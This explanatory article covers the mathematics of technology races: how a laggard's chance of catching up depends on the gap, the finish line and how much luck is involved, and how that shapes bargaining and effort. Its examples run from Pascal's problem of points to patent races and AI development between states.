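# How a Laggard's Chance of Catching Up in a Technology Race Affects Both Sides' Willingness to Make a Deal

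## The race, the gap and the choice between racing and a deal

A technology race is a contest in which rivals try to develop the same thing and the first to succeed takes most or all of the reward. Patent races are the textbook case. Grossman and Shapiro (1985) point out in *Dynamic R&D Competition* that if a discovery is patentable and nobody can invent around the patent, the firm that finishes second may earn nothing. States also run such races. Stafford and Trager (2022) observe in *The IAEA Solution* that a country that has almost built a nuclear weapon has gained very little, because its position changes all at once with the last breakthrough. They and several later authors treat advanced artificial intelligence as a similar prize.

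In the simplest version of the race, two players compete to develop a decisive technology, one that gives whichever player gets it first a large and lasting advantage over the other. The leader is the player with more relevant knowledge at a given moment, and the laggard is the player with less. If the laggard overtakes the leader, they swap labels.

Racing costs money, and some technologies endanger both sides if either hurries, so both might do better to make a deal. Whether they can, and on what terms, depends a lot on the laggard's chance of catching up.

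### Being behind, catching up and winning

The knowledge gap is how far the leader is ahead, measured in discoveries or capability. Three other quantities depend on it, and people often confuse them. The catch-up probability is the chance that the laggard closes the gap before the race ends. The win probability is the chance that a player reaches the decisive technology first. Catch-up time is how long the laggard would need to close the gap if the leader stopped.

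A gambling problem from 1654 helps distinguish the race, the gap and the choice between racing and a deal. In a letter printed in *Fermat and Pascal on Probability*, Pascal imagines two gamblers who have each staked 32 pistoles (gold coins) on a game of even chances. Each throw gives one of them a point, and the first to reach three points takes all 64 pistoles. They stop playing with the score at two to one, and the problem is how they should divide the money.

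If they had played on, the laggard would have had an even chance of drawing level on the next throw, and then an even chance of winning from two-all. The catch-up probability is therefore one half and the win probability one quarter. Catch-up time assumes that the leader stands still, so calculating it requires a change to the rules. If the leader's points no longer counted and the laggard still scored on half the throws, the laggard would need two throws on average to draw level. The table extends the calculation to the two other scores at which one player leads. Its last column shows the laggard's share of the pot in Pascal's solution.

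| Score | Knowledge gap | Catch-up probability | Win probability | Average catch-up time | Laggard's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 point | 5/8 | 5/16 | 2 throws | 20 pistoles |
| 2–1 | 1 point | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 throws | 16 pistoles |
| 2–0 | 2 points | 1/4 | 1/8 | 4 throws | 8 pistoles |

The laggard's chances depend on how much of the game is left as well as on the size of the gap. The gap and the catch-up time are the same at 1–0 and 2–1, but the laggard's chances are worse at 2–1 because the game is closer to its end.

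In Pascal's game the win probability is always half the catch-up probability, because the gamblers have equal chances once they are level. Real rivals may not be equal at that point. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries developing AI, with the laggard six months behind. In one scenario, the leader halts for three years while the laggard secretly continues. The laggard overtakes the leader about a year into the halt, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the race first, in month 39.6, because at equal capability the laggard's own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace. The laggard is therefore certain to lose even though it is certain to catch up, so overtaking benefits it only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

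Gan also separates catch-up time from the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader stood where the laggard stands now. In the scenario, the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve. Catching up takes longer because much of the laggard's progress comes from diffusion (knowledge that reaches it from the leader), and this source shrinks as the gap closes. Both figures are assumptions borrowed from a published scenario, not measurements. The distinction matters whatever the numbers, because a government that hears its rival is "six months behind" still doesn't know how long it could stop before the rival caught up.

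Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead raises the leader's probability of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use the word in this sense in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. It is separate from the size of the prize, though the two are easy to confuse. A coin toss for a fortune has no decisiveness, because nothing either player did beforehand affects the result. A chess match between a grandmaster and a beginner is highly decisive, even if the prize is small.

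### What racing is worth

With the score at two to one, Pascal gave 48 of the 64 pistoles in the pot to the leader and 16 to the laggard. He reasoned that the leader is sure of 32 even after losing the next throw, because the score would then be level and each player could take back the original stake. Each player has an even chance of winning the other 32, so they should split them equally. The laggard's 16 is a quarter of the pot, which matches the laggard's one-in-four chance of winning the game. A laggard who cares only about the average result should refuse anything less and keep playing.

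That figure is the laggard's no-deal payoff: what a player expects to get if the two sides race. It sets the least that the player will accept in a deal. Pascal's gamblers lose nothing by playing on, whereas real races consume money and talent, so the general form needs another term:

no-deal payoff = value of losing + (win probability × stakes) − cost of racing

The stakes are the difference between winning and losing, including both what the winner gains and what the loser suffers. A race for domination can therefore have higher stakes than a race for a market of the same cash value. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) rate the winner's advantage on a scale from 0, where finishing first brings no special benefit, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If the technology can cause accidents that hurt both players, the expected harm is also subtracted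 from the no-deal payoff.

The standard illustration for war comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two sides must divide $100. Either can refuse and fight, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side. Neither will take less than $30, and both do better than fighting with any split that gives each more than $30.

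If the laggard's win probability falls to one quarter, its no-deal payoff drops to $5 and the leader's rises to $55. The minimums the two sides would accept still add up to $60, as they did at even odds, which leaves the same $40 of room for a deal. So in this simple setting, a wider gap changes what each side gets but doesn't make a deal harder to find. The gap threatens the deal only when there is some further obstacle. Fearon attributes most bargaining failures of this kind to private information, which gives each side a motive to bluff about its strength, and to promises that a side would later have reason to break.

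Rivals can settle in several ways. In a payment, the leader gives the laggard money or something else of value to stay out of the race. In a technology-sharing pact, the laggard gives up the decisive technology and the leader shares other knowledge in return. In a mutual pause, both sides stop advancing and the gap stays as it is.

### Why anyone would keep the bargain

Rival states, unlike firms, mostly cannot take a broken contract to court, so they need a self-enforcing deal, one that each side keeps because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Game theorists look for such deals among equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

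Roussel and colleagues explain equilibrium with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather have company than go to their favourite. If both go to the same shop, neither wants to switch, so there are two equilibria, one for each shop. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and when there are several, they may not find the better one.

A race can have a much worse structure. In Gan's illustrative numbers, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that races while the other pauses gets 3.2 and leaves its rival with 0.6. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the countries cannot avoid this outcome in a single round with nobody checking. Roussel and colleagues argue that a race to advanced AI need not have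 this form, because if states fear losing control of the technology enough, their situation is closer to that of the coffee shops, with mutual restraint as one of the equilibria.

Repeating the game offers a way out of the dilemma, since a player who cheats now may be punished later. The harshest punishment rule is the grim trigger, under which a player cooperates until the other side defects, then races for good. How well it works depends on discounting, which means valuing a later payoff less than the same payoff now. If the discount factor, written δ, is 0.9, then 10 units next year are worth 9 today.

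Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, works through a case in which cooperation brings each player 5 in every round, while cheating brings 10 once and nothing afterwards. Under the grim trigger a player compares the whole stream with the single windfall:

5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5 / (1 − δ), against 10

Cooperation holds if both sides value next round's payoff at least half as much as today's (δ ≥ ½), which isn't a demanding standard.

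This cooperation would fail if the players knew which round was the last. Both would cheat in that round because they couldn't be punished later, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the game instead has the same chance of ending after every round, the players never know that a round is the last, and the chance of ending works much like extra discounting. Technology races can plausibly resemble this, because nobody knows how many discoveries remain. Stafford and Trager assume in their model that each new discovery by the leader has the same chance of producing the decisive technology.

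The player must also be willing to carry out the threat behind the bargain. Economists ensure this by requiring subgame perfection, which means that the players' strategies must remain an equilibrium from every later point in the game. In Rasmusen's example the rounds are identical, so the threat is as strong in the hundredth round as in the first. In a race, the players' positions change, and the strength of a laggard's threat to resume racing depends on its chance of winning. If the gap grows while the deal is in force, the laggard gradually loses its ability to enforce the deal. This is why a promise to share knowledge can hold when a promise of regular payments would fail.

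### Where the question came from

Economists were the first to study races, and they focused on patents. In the models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum, published between 1979 and 1982, a firm's chance of making the discovery depended only on its current spending, not on its past research, so no firm could be ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), remark that such a contest is hardly a race. In their own model experience accumulates, and they asked when a laggard that cannot leapfrog, or jump ahead, will give up. Two years later Grossman and Shapiro divided the research into two stages, so one firm could be a full stage ahead. They also studied deals made partway through, including a licence under which the leader shares its first-stage result, but these deals were between firms, which could rely on contract law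 to enforce them.

Most models of arms races in international relations are about piling up weapons that both sides already know how to make. Stafford and Trager note that returns diminish in such a race, because one more ship matters far less to a fleet of a hundred than to a fleet of one. The returns to being first to a new technology don't diminish in this way. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman extended the analysis to AI in 2016, with a model in which competitors skimp on safety to get ahead. Their model has a single round with a known finish, so neither side can reward or punish the other for what it did earlier. Other models use repeated games, which allow punishment, but they give the players no stock of weapons or knowledge that carries over from one round to the next.

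Stafford and Trager combined these elements in a 2022 model. Players accumulate discoveries through luck and effort, do not know where the finish line is, and can cause accidents that hurt both sides. The leader may also share some of its knowledge with the laggard. The model made the gap between them the central variable in bargaining over a dangerous technology.

As a laggard's chance of winning falls, it will settle for less, but the leader also gains less by buying it off. A wider gap therefore does not necessarily make a deal easier. In Fearon's example, lowering the laggard's chance from one in two to one in four cuts the least it will accept from $30 to $5, and the most the leader will concede from $70 to $45. Below one in five, fighting costs the laggard more than it can expect to win, so it would stay out for nothing and the leader has no reason to offer anything.

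With those numbers, a deal is still possible, because the leader's offer covers the laggard's demand for as long as the laggard is willing to race at all. But a laggard who is far behind might keep researching anyway because the smaller discoveries along the way are worth the effort. The leader may then lose interest in a deal while the laggard is still in the race. According to *The IAEA Solution*, when the rewards of finishing first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

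## How the chance of overtaking falls as the gap grows

A wider gap lowers the laggard's chance of winning. How steeply it falls depends on how much of the race is left and how much luck research involves. Three formulas cover the main cases. The first applies when nobody knows where the finish line is, and the second when both players know how many steps remain. The third converts a difference in capability directly into odds, without counting steps.

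All three hold both players' effort fixed, although real rivals may work harder or give up as the gap changes. They also leave out diffusion, which in Gan's model narrows the gap faster when the gap is wider.

### A race with an unknown finish line

In Stafford and Trager's model, a player doing research makes a discovery with probability v in each period. Discoveries build on one another, so a laggard must repeat the leader's discoveries before it can make new ones. Only a discovery that goes beyond the leader's current knowledge can be the decisive technology, and each of these frontier discoveries has the same probability, t, of being it. The decisive technology is therefore always 1/t frontier discoveries away on average, however many discoveries the players have already made.

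The catch-up probability follows from these assumptions in a few lines. Suppose the laggard is one discovery behind, and let x be the probability that it draws level before the race ends. One period can go in five ways:

| What happens in the period | Probability | If v = 0.4 and t = 0.1 | Laggard's chance of drawing level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the laggard makes a discovery | v(1−v) | 0.240 | 1 |
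| Only the leader does, and the race goes on | v(1−v)(1−t) | 0.216 | x² |
| Both do, and the race goes on | v²(1−t) | 0.144 | x |
| Neither does | (1−v)² | 0.360 | x |
| The leader finds the decisive technology | vt | 0.040 | 0 |

The x² in the second row is the chance of closing a gap of two. The laggard has to gain one step on the leader and then another. Each gain has probability x, because the finish is no nearer on average after the first gain than before it. By the same reasoning, the chance of catching up from a gap of G is x^G.

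Multiplying each row's probability by the chance in its last column and adding up the results gives an equation for x:

x = v(1−v) + [v²(1−t) + (1−v)²]x + v(1−v)(1−t)x²

Moving everything to one side turns this into a quadratic:

v(1−v)(1−t)x² − [2v(1−v) + v²t]x + v(1−v) = 0

The quadratic has two solutions, and x is the smaller one because only that one can be a probability. The left side is positive at x = 0 and equals −vt, which is negative, at x = 1, so one solution lies between 0 and 1 and the other lies above 1. The lecture notes *Classification of chains and states* give the general rule that the chance of ever reaching a given state is the smallest non-negative solution of equations like these.

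Stafford and Trager use v = 0.4 and t = 0.1 in one of their examples. With these values, the equation becomes 0.216x² − 0.496x + 0.24 = 0, and its solutions are 0.693 and 1.603. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a laggard one discovery behind has a 69 percent chance of drawing level.

The laggard's win probability is half its catch-up probability, as in Pascal's game. A laggard that moves up one discovery at a time must draw level before it can win, and the players then have equal chances. If both reach the threshold in the same period, Stafford and Trager give each a 50 percent chance of winning. The laggard therefore wins about 35 percent of the time from a gap of one, 24 percent from two, 17 percent from three, 12 percent from four and 1.3 percent from ten. Each discovery added to the gap reduces the chance by the same proportion, so it never reaches zero.

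The laggard's chance of winning falls more slowly with the gap when the race is longer. If t is 0.02, an average of 50 frontier discoveries remain instead of 10, and x rises to 0.841. The laggard's win probability is then 42 percent at a gap of one, 35 percent at two, 30 percent at three and 25 percent at four. A laggard four behind in the long race has a slightly better chance than a laggard two behind in the short one.

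Making the race five times as long only about doubles the gap that leaves the laggard one chance in four of winning, from 1.9 discoveries to 4.0. This is because good and bad luck partly cancel out over a long race, so the difference between two players' luck grows roughly with the square root of the number of discoveries.

The laggard's chances also depend on v, for a less obvious reason. If v were 1, both players would make a discovery in every period, the gap would never change and the laggard could not catch up. Research would have no luck in it. At v = 0.8 a laggard one discovery behind wins 26 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent at v = 0.4. If discoveries are so rare that two almost never fall in the same period, the quadratic simplifies and its solution is

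x = 1/(1 + √t)

For t = 0.1 this gives x = 0.76 and a win probability of 38 percent at a gap of one. The formula in this last case does not depend on the speed of research, so doubling both players' speed would end the race sooner without changing either player's chance of winning.

### A race with a known finish line

In some races, the players know how many steps they need to finish. The simplest version is Pascal's problem of points, in which the leader needs fewer steps than the laggard and each new step is equally likely to go to either.

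Pascal and Fermat, in *Correspondence on the Problem of Points*, discuss a game in which the leader needs two more points and the laggard three. Fermat observes that four more rounds must decide the game. Four rounds can turn out in 16 equally likely ways. The leader gets at least two points in 11 of them, and the laggard gets at least three in the other 5, so the players should divide the pot 11 to 5.

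Pascal's colleague Roberval objected that the game might stop after two or three rounds, so it made no sense to count as if there were always four. Pascal replied that the players could agree to play all four without gaining or losing anything, because once one of them has enough points, the remaining rounds cannot bring the other up to the target.

The same count works for any score. If the leader needs a steps and the laggard is G behind, the race is over after at most 2a + G − 1 steps, and the laggard wins if it takes at least a + G of them. For a gap of two, the results are:

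- When the leader needs 1 more step, as at 2–0 in Pascal's game, the laggard's chance is 12.5 percent.
- When the leader needs 3, the laggard must take at least 5 of the next 7, which happens in 29 cases out of 128, or 23 percent.
- When the leader needs 10, the laggard must take at least 12 of the next 21. Its chance is 33 percent.

When the finish line is known, the laggard's chance depends on more than the size of the gap, and here it varies by a factor of more than two and a half. Niccolò Tartaglia missed this in the sixteenth century, when he proposed dividing the pot according to the size of the lead relative to the length of the whole game. In a game to 100, his rule divides the pot the same way at 65–55 as at 99–89, although the laggard's real chance is about 13 percent at 65–55 and 1 in 2,048 at 99–89.

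If the finish line is unknown, the laggard's chance of winning is an average of its chances over the possible finish lines. This average is lower than its chance with a known finish at the average distance, because a finish nearer than average hurts the laggard more than one equally far beyond the average helps it. For example, if discoveries come one at a time and an average of 10 frontier discoveries remain, a laggard two behind wins 29 percent of the time, against 33 percent if both sides know that the leader needs exactly 10.

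These figures assume that the two players are equally good at research, but a modest difference in ability can matter as much as the gap itself. Suppose again that the leader needs 3 more steps and the laggard 5, but the laggard has a 40 percent chance of taking each step instead of 50. Its chance of winning drops from 23 percent to just under 10. An equally able laggard would have to be four steps behind to have odds that low.

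### From capability to odds

Many models skip the individual discoveries and use a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' strengths directly into chances of winning. Economists apply such formulas to wars, elections, lawsuits and lobbying as well as to research. The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares the two main families. If A is the leader's strength and B the laggard's, the laggard's win probability is:

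ratio form: B^m / (A^m + B^m)

difference form: 1 / (1 + exp[k(A − B)])

Here exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets, and m and k determine how much a given advantage counts. The difference form is also called the logistic function.

The two forms give different results when both sides improve equally. Suppose the leader's strength is 100 and the laggard's is 50. With m = 1, the ratio form gives the laggard a 33 percent chance. If each side then gains 100, the laggard's chance rises to 43 percent, because its strength is now three-quarters of the leader's instead of half. Under the difference form with k = 0.04, the laggard's chance is 12 percent both before and after, because the difference is still 50.

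Hirshleifer favours the difference form for many conflicts because, under the ratio form, a side that contributes nothing has no chance against an opponent that contributes anything, whereas a country that surrenders often keeps something. He also argues that in war a side gains most by going from slightly weaker than its enemy to slightly stronger. The difference form fits this, since its logistic curve is steepest where the sides are equal. The argument about surrender applies less well to a technology race than the one about near-equality, because a player that does no research will not make the discovery.

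The choice between the ratio and logistic forms is partly a choice of units. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya) points out that taking logarithms converts the ratio form into the logistic one. If each doubling of research output counts as one unit of capability, a model based on ratios of output is the same as one based on differences in capability.

Jia and colleagues also derive the logistic curve from a model in which each player's performance is its capability plus a random amount of luck, and the better performance wins. The laggard therefore wins if its luck exceeds the leader's by more than the gap. Its chance of winning follows a logistic curve exactly if luck has an extreme-value distribution, which often describes the largest of many random draws. If luck follows a bell curve instead, the chance follows a similar S-shaped curve that has no simple formula.

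Roussel and colleagues apply the logistic form to two states developing superintelligent AI. When both states follow the same policy, they set the laggard's win probability at

1 / (1 + exp(gap/noise))

The laggard's chance of overtaking is one half when the gap is zero, whatever the noise. At a gap of 0.2, the chance is 12 percent when the noise is 0.1 and 27 percent when the noise is 0.2. The chance depends only on the gap divided by the noise, so doubling the noise has the same effect as halving the gap. A gap of 0.2 therefore can't be called large or small without knowing the noise, especially as Roussel and colleagues combine computing power, research progress and national income into one measure of capability that has no natural unit.

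The noise in the formula can't represent uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, although they interpret it that way, because the two sides' chances of winning always add up to one. More noise makes it less certain who will win, but never makes it more likely that nobody will. Jia and colleagues describe a variant that allows for nobody winning by adding a constant to the bottom of the fraction. If the strengths are 100 and 50 and the constant is 50, the leader wins half the time, the laggard wins a quarter of the time, and nobody wins the remaining quarter of the time.

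### Decisiveness as a parameter

Decisiveness, the extent to which a small lead improves the leader's odds, is measured by the number that multiplies the gap inside the logistic function. Emery-Xu and colleagues write this number as m, and Hirshleifer writes it as k. In the formula of Roussel and colleagues, it equals one divided by the noise, so noise of 0.1 means a decisiveness of 10, and noise of 0.2 means 5.

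Its two extremes are easy to work out. As decisiveness falls to zero, the exponential approaches 1 and the laggard's chance approaches one half, however far behind it is. The race has become a lottery. As the noise falls to zero, decisiveness grows without limit. Any positive gap divided by a vanishing amount of noise becomes enormous, so the exponential does too, and the laggard's chance goes to zero:

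gap > 0 and noise → 0: laggard's win probability → 0, leader's → 1

In the extreme case, the leader wins for certain even if its lead is tiny, and only an exact tie leaves the result open. Hirshleifer notes that the same is true of the equations of military combat that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, in which the larger force always wins once differences in fighting effectiveness are taken into account. The AI race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also works this way. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat that model as the limiting case of their own, but they think its assumption of a certain win is too strong for research, where luck can give the weaker team the discovery.

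Decisiveness can change during a race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues show with the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass, the amount of uranium-235 needed for an explosion, ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of work or an extra factory would help. By 1942 scientists had narrowed the range enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long the remaining work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that decisiveness had risen considerably.

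The problem of points suggests that part of the rise would have happened anyway, because the finish was closer. The logistic formula needs a decisiveness of 0.36 per step to match the odds when the laggard is one step behind and the leader has ten steps left. That figure rises to 0.65 with three steps left and to 1.10 with one. Research is equally uncertain throughout this example, and the lead becomes more decisive only because the laggard has less time to catch up.

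This also means that knowing where the finish line is doesn't necessarily favour the leader. A laggard two steps behind is slightly better off knowing that exactly ten steps remain than facing an unknown finish ten steps away on average. The bomb scientists were learning both how far they had to go and which efforts would get them there. The noise in the logistic formula represents the uncertainty about which efforts would work, not the uncertainty about the distance.

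### How the curves compare

The table gives the laggard's chance of winning, in percent, under each set of assumptions. The unknown-finish columns use v = 0.4. In the logistic column, one step of the gap counts as 0.1 and the noise is 0.2.

| Gap | Unknown finish, 10 discoveries left on average | Unknown finish, 50 left on average | Known finish, leader needs 10 | Known finish, leader needs 3 | Known finish, leader needs 1 | Logistic |
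|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 34.7 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 34.4 | 25.0 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 24.0 | 35.3 | 33.2 | 22.7 | 12.5 | 26.9 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 29.7 | 26.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 11.9 |

In every column, the laggard's chance of overtaking falls by the most percentage points at the first step. With an unknown finish and an average of ten discoveries left, going from level to one behind lowers the chance by 15 points, while going from three behind to four behind, when the chance is already low, lowers it by only 5.

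In proportional terms, however, each further step has the same effect when the finish is unknown, removing 31 percent of the laggard's remaining chance in the first column of results. Under the logistic formula, the share removed grows from 24 percent for the first step to 35 percent for the fourth. By a gap of ten steps, the logistic formula gives the laggard a 0.7 percent chance, about half of what the unknown-finish curve gives.

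Pascal noticed a qualification to the rule about first steps. The known-finish columns keep the leader's remaining distance fixed and move the laggard further back. If the leader instead pulls away by winning several rounds in a row, each win also brings the end of the game closer. In Pascal's table for a game to six, in which each player stakes 256 pistoles, the leader's successive wins are worth 63, 63, 56, 42, 24 and 8 pistoles of the opponent's stake. The second win is worth exactly as much as the first, and the value falls only after that.

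Under the ratio form, the effect of a widening gap depends on whose strength changes. When the leader pulls away from a laggard of fixed strength, the first steps again reduce the laggard's chance the most. This is not so when the laggard weakens and the leader stays at 100. With m = 1, a drop in the laggard's strength from 100 to 90 lowers its chance by 2.6 percentage points, and a drop from 90 to 80 lowers it by 2.9. Knowledge races mostly resemble the case in which the leader pulls away, since neither side forgets what it has discovered.

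The choice of formula matters less than the numbers that go into it. The logistic column describes a single comparison of strength and luck, and the first unknown-finish column describes a long series of discoveries, yet the two stay within about three percentage points of each other at every gap shown. But within the known-finish columns, the laggard's chance at a gap of two ranges from 12.5 to 33 percent. An analyst who knows the gap but not how much of the race remains, or how noisy it is, can say little about the odds. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and the values of v, t and noise here are illustrations, not measurements of any real race.

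## How effort and risk-taking change with the gap

The curves so far are for fixed effort, but a player that is behind can work harder, quit or take bigger risks. These choices can matter more than the size of the gap. In some models, a laggard with nearly even odds quits at once, so a small disadvantage leads to certain defeat. In others, it works harder than the leader. Which happens depends mainly on whether the laggard could ever take the lead and how much it must spend to stay in the race.

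### How a small lead can end a race

Fudenberg and colleagues analyse a race in which progress does not depend on luck. Each player needs a fixed number of steps to finish and may take none, one or two in each period. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Neither player sees the other's choice until the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are level, each has an even chance of the prize.

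Suppose the prize is 20, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 4. Solving such a race means working backwards from the end.

Say the leader needs one more step and the laggard needs two. If the leader expects the laggard to quit, it will save money by taking a single step. But then the laggard could take two, draw level and gain half the prize on average, which is 10, for a cost of 4. A leader that expects this will take two steps and win outright, in which case the laggard should quit after all. No fixed pair of choices survives this reasoning, so both players randomise, each with odds that leave the other indifferent:

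- The laggard is indifferent between quitting and chasing if 10 times the chance of a slow leader equals the cost of 4. The leader therefore takes one step 40 percent of the time.
- The leader gets 16 for certain by taking two steps. By taking one, it gets 19 if the laggard quits and 9 if the laggard chases, and these average 16 if the laggard quits 70 percent of the time.

The laggard chases 30 percent of the time. It draws level in 40 percent of those chases and wins half the races in which it draws level, so its overall chance of winning is 6 percent. Its average gain from racing is zero.

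If the leader needs two steps to finish and the laggard needs four, the laggard can at best spend 4 to close the gap to one step, and being one step behind is worth nothing on average. So the laggard quits, and the leader finishes at the cheaper pace. The same argument applies to any two-step gap, however many steps remain.

| Position | Leader's choice | Laggard's choice | Laggard's win probability | Average gain (leader, laggard) |
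|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, one step left | Two steps | Two steps | 50% | 6, 6 |
| Laggard one behind, leader needs one | Two steps 60% of the time, otherwise one | Quits 70% of the time, otherwise two steps | 6% | 16, 0 |
| Laggard two behind, leader needs one | One step | Quits | 0 | 19, 0 |

In Pascal's game, a laggard at the same stage still has a 25 percent chance of winning if it is one step behind and a 12.5 percent chance if it is two steps behind. A bigger prize doesn't help a laggard who is two steps behind, because moving up to one step behind would still be worth nothing. It does make players who are level compete at full speed for longer.

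When the gap is one, the laggard has a chance only because the leader sees its effort after a delay. As this delay shrinks, the race approaches one in which any lead makes the laggard quit. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, attributes the same result to the 1985 models of Christopher Harris and John Vickers.

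A laggard may give up even when the final discovery depends on luck. In another version of the race, discovery is random and each player's chance of making it grows with experience. Research would be profitable for one player but not for two. The player that started first is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and after that it will never quit. The laggard foresees that it would lose money by staying, so it quits at the beginning. It quits even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the favourite.

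The argument fails if both players would gain from racing to the end, since neither could then scare the other off. This exception is important for a decisive technology because a laggard with a modest chance of catching up may have good reason to continue if the stakes are very large compared with the cost of research.

### What keeps a laggard in the race

A laggard will also stay if it has a chance to leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show this by dividing the research into two stages, each of which ends with a random breakthrough. Suppose the prize is 100, and a player working alone would spend an average of 60 to complete the first stage and 20 to complete the second. Once one player finishes the first stage, it can expect a net gain of 80 if the laggard quits. If the laggard continued, it could at best draw level in the second stage, where each player's expected gain is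 40. It would have to spend at a rate of 60 per breakthrough to gain that 40, so it quits.

Before the first breakthrough, though, both players want to race. Each has an even chance of getting the 80, and because the breakthrough comes twice as fast with two players searching, each expects to spend only 30, for an average gain of 10. The player with less experience may make the breakthrough first, and then the former leader quits. The race still ends early, but a small initial lead no longer decides who wins.

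In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, progress through every stage is uncertain. According to Doraszelski, a laggard in this kind of model doesn't quit immediately, but it spends less than the leader and so tends to fall further behind. Its chance of winning then falls faster than in the fixed-effort curves, but doesn't drop straight to zero.

Doraszelski thinks real laggards often do the opposite, and gives the race to sequence the human genome as an example. Celera Genomics entered in 1998 as the underdog. The publicly funded Human Genome Project responded by moving its target date from 2005 to 2003, but by Doraszelski's account Celera still finished a draft first, in 2000.

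In Doraszelski's own model, a player's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on its current effort and its accumulated knowledge:

discovery rate = λ × effort + γ × knowledge^ψ

The constant λ measures how much current research counts, γ measures how much past research counts, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge brings diminishing or increasing returns. If γ is zero, the race is like the early patent models, in which nobody could be ahead. If γ is positive, the leader's accumulated knowledge still gives it a chance of success when it slows down. The leader therefore gains less from extra effort, and the laggard eventually works harder than the leader. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect.

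When ψ is greater than 1, however, the first units of knowledge add little to the chance of discovery, and a laggard may work less than the leader early in the race.

The models also differ in what they assume about costs. In the step-by-step race, a laggard two steps behind must pay for a full step or quit, and a single step is useless to it. In Doraszelski's model, a laggard can choose any level of effort and the first small amount costs almost nothing, so some effort is always worthwhile. Large costs that can't be divided, such as those of a factory or a training run, make quitting more likely.

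Extra effort by the laggard makes its chance of winning fall more slowly as the gap widens, but doesn't necessarily make it the favourite, because the leader still has more knowledge.

### What players do in the laboratory

Kassab and Xie (2025) tested a version of the step-by-step race in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, with 94 people in Montreal who ran 470 races in pairs. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units of experimental money. In each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, which cost 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units, and if both invested, each received an extra point. Some pairs started level, while in others one player started two or four points ahead. Long races started at 0 points and short races at 8, with any lead added to the leader's starting score.

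In equilibrium, players who are level should choose 2, and once the gap is at least two points, the leader should choose 1 and the laggard 0. The averages followed the predicted order, but laggards were far from giving up:

| Position at the start of the round | Mean effort, long races | Mean effort, short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leader | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Laggard | 0.84 | 0.96 |

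This effort did the laggards little good, as players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. Some of the laggards' persistence probably came from inexperience, since their mean effort in the long races was 1.10 when those races came first in the session and 0.59 when they came second.

An earlier experiment had a different result. Kassab and Xie report that Daniel Zizzo's 2002 test of the 1987 Harris and Vickers model found that leaders did not invest more than laggards. Progress was uncertain in Zizzo's experiment, whereas in Kassab and Xie's it depended only on the players' choices. This difference fits the idea that laggards are less discouraged when luck affects progress, but two experiments with different rules are not enough to establish it. Neither experiment supports assuming that a laggard is certain to quit.

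### Long shots

A laggard can try a different route from the leader's. In the 1980s, the physicists Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a record-breaking superconductor by working on perovskites, a class of metal oxides. Most of their field expected the next advance to come from organic compounds, in which neither was an expert. Andrews (2016) uses their case in *Two Ways to the Top* to argue that researchers who are far behind on the conventional idea give up less by pursuing an unlikely one.

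The firms in Andrews's model repeatedly compete to improve a product, and each can choose between two research methods. The standard method is more likely to succeed for the same effort, but its cost to the laggard rises with the gap, because the laggard must first acquire the leader's knowledge and skills. The cost of the other method, which Andrews calls "crazy", doesn't depend on the gap. A single success with either method puts the laggard in front.

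If the laggard can use only the standard method, its effort falls as the gap grows. If it can also try a long shot, it switches to that once the gap is wide enough. Its effort then stays constant, so the leader cannot discourage it by pulling further ahead.

If the long shot becomes cheaper, a laggard that is far behind works harder. But when the gap is small, both players work less, because falling far behind would hurt the laggard less and a large lead would be worth less to the leader.

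Andrews's firms compete forever and there is no decisive technology, but the same idea can be applied to a race that has one. In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader finds the decisive technology with probability 0.04 per period. Suppose the laggard has an independent method that would find it with probability 0.002 per period, whatever the gap. This method gives the laggard a chance of winning close to 0.002/(0.002 + 0.04), or about 5 percent. On the ordinary route, its chance is 5.5 percent when it is six discoveries behind and 3.8 percent when it is seven behind. A laggard that had to choose one method and keep to it would therefore do better with the independent method if it were seven or more discoveries behind.

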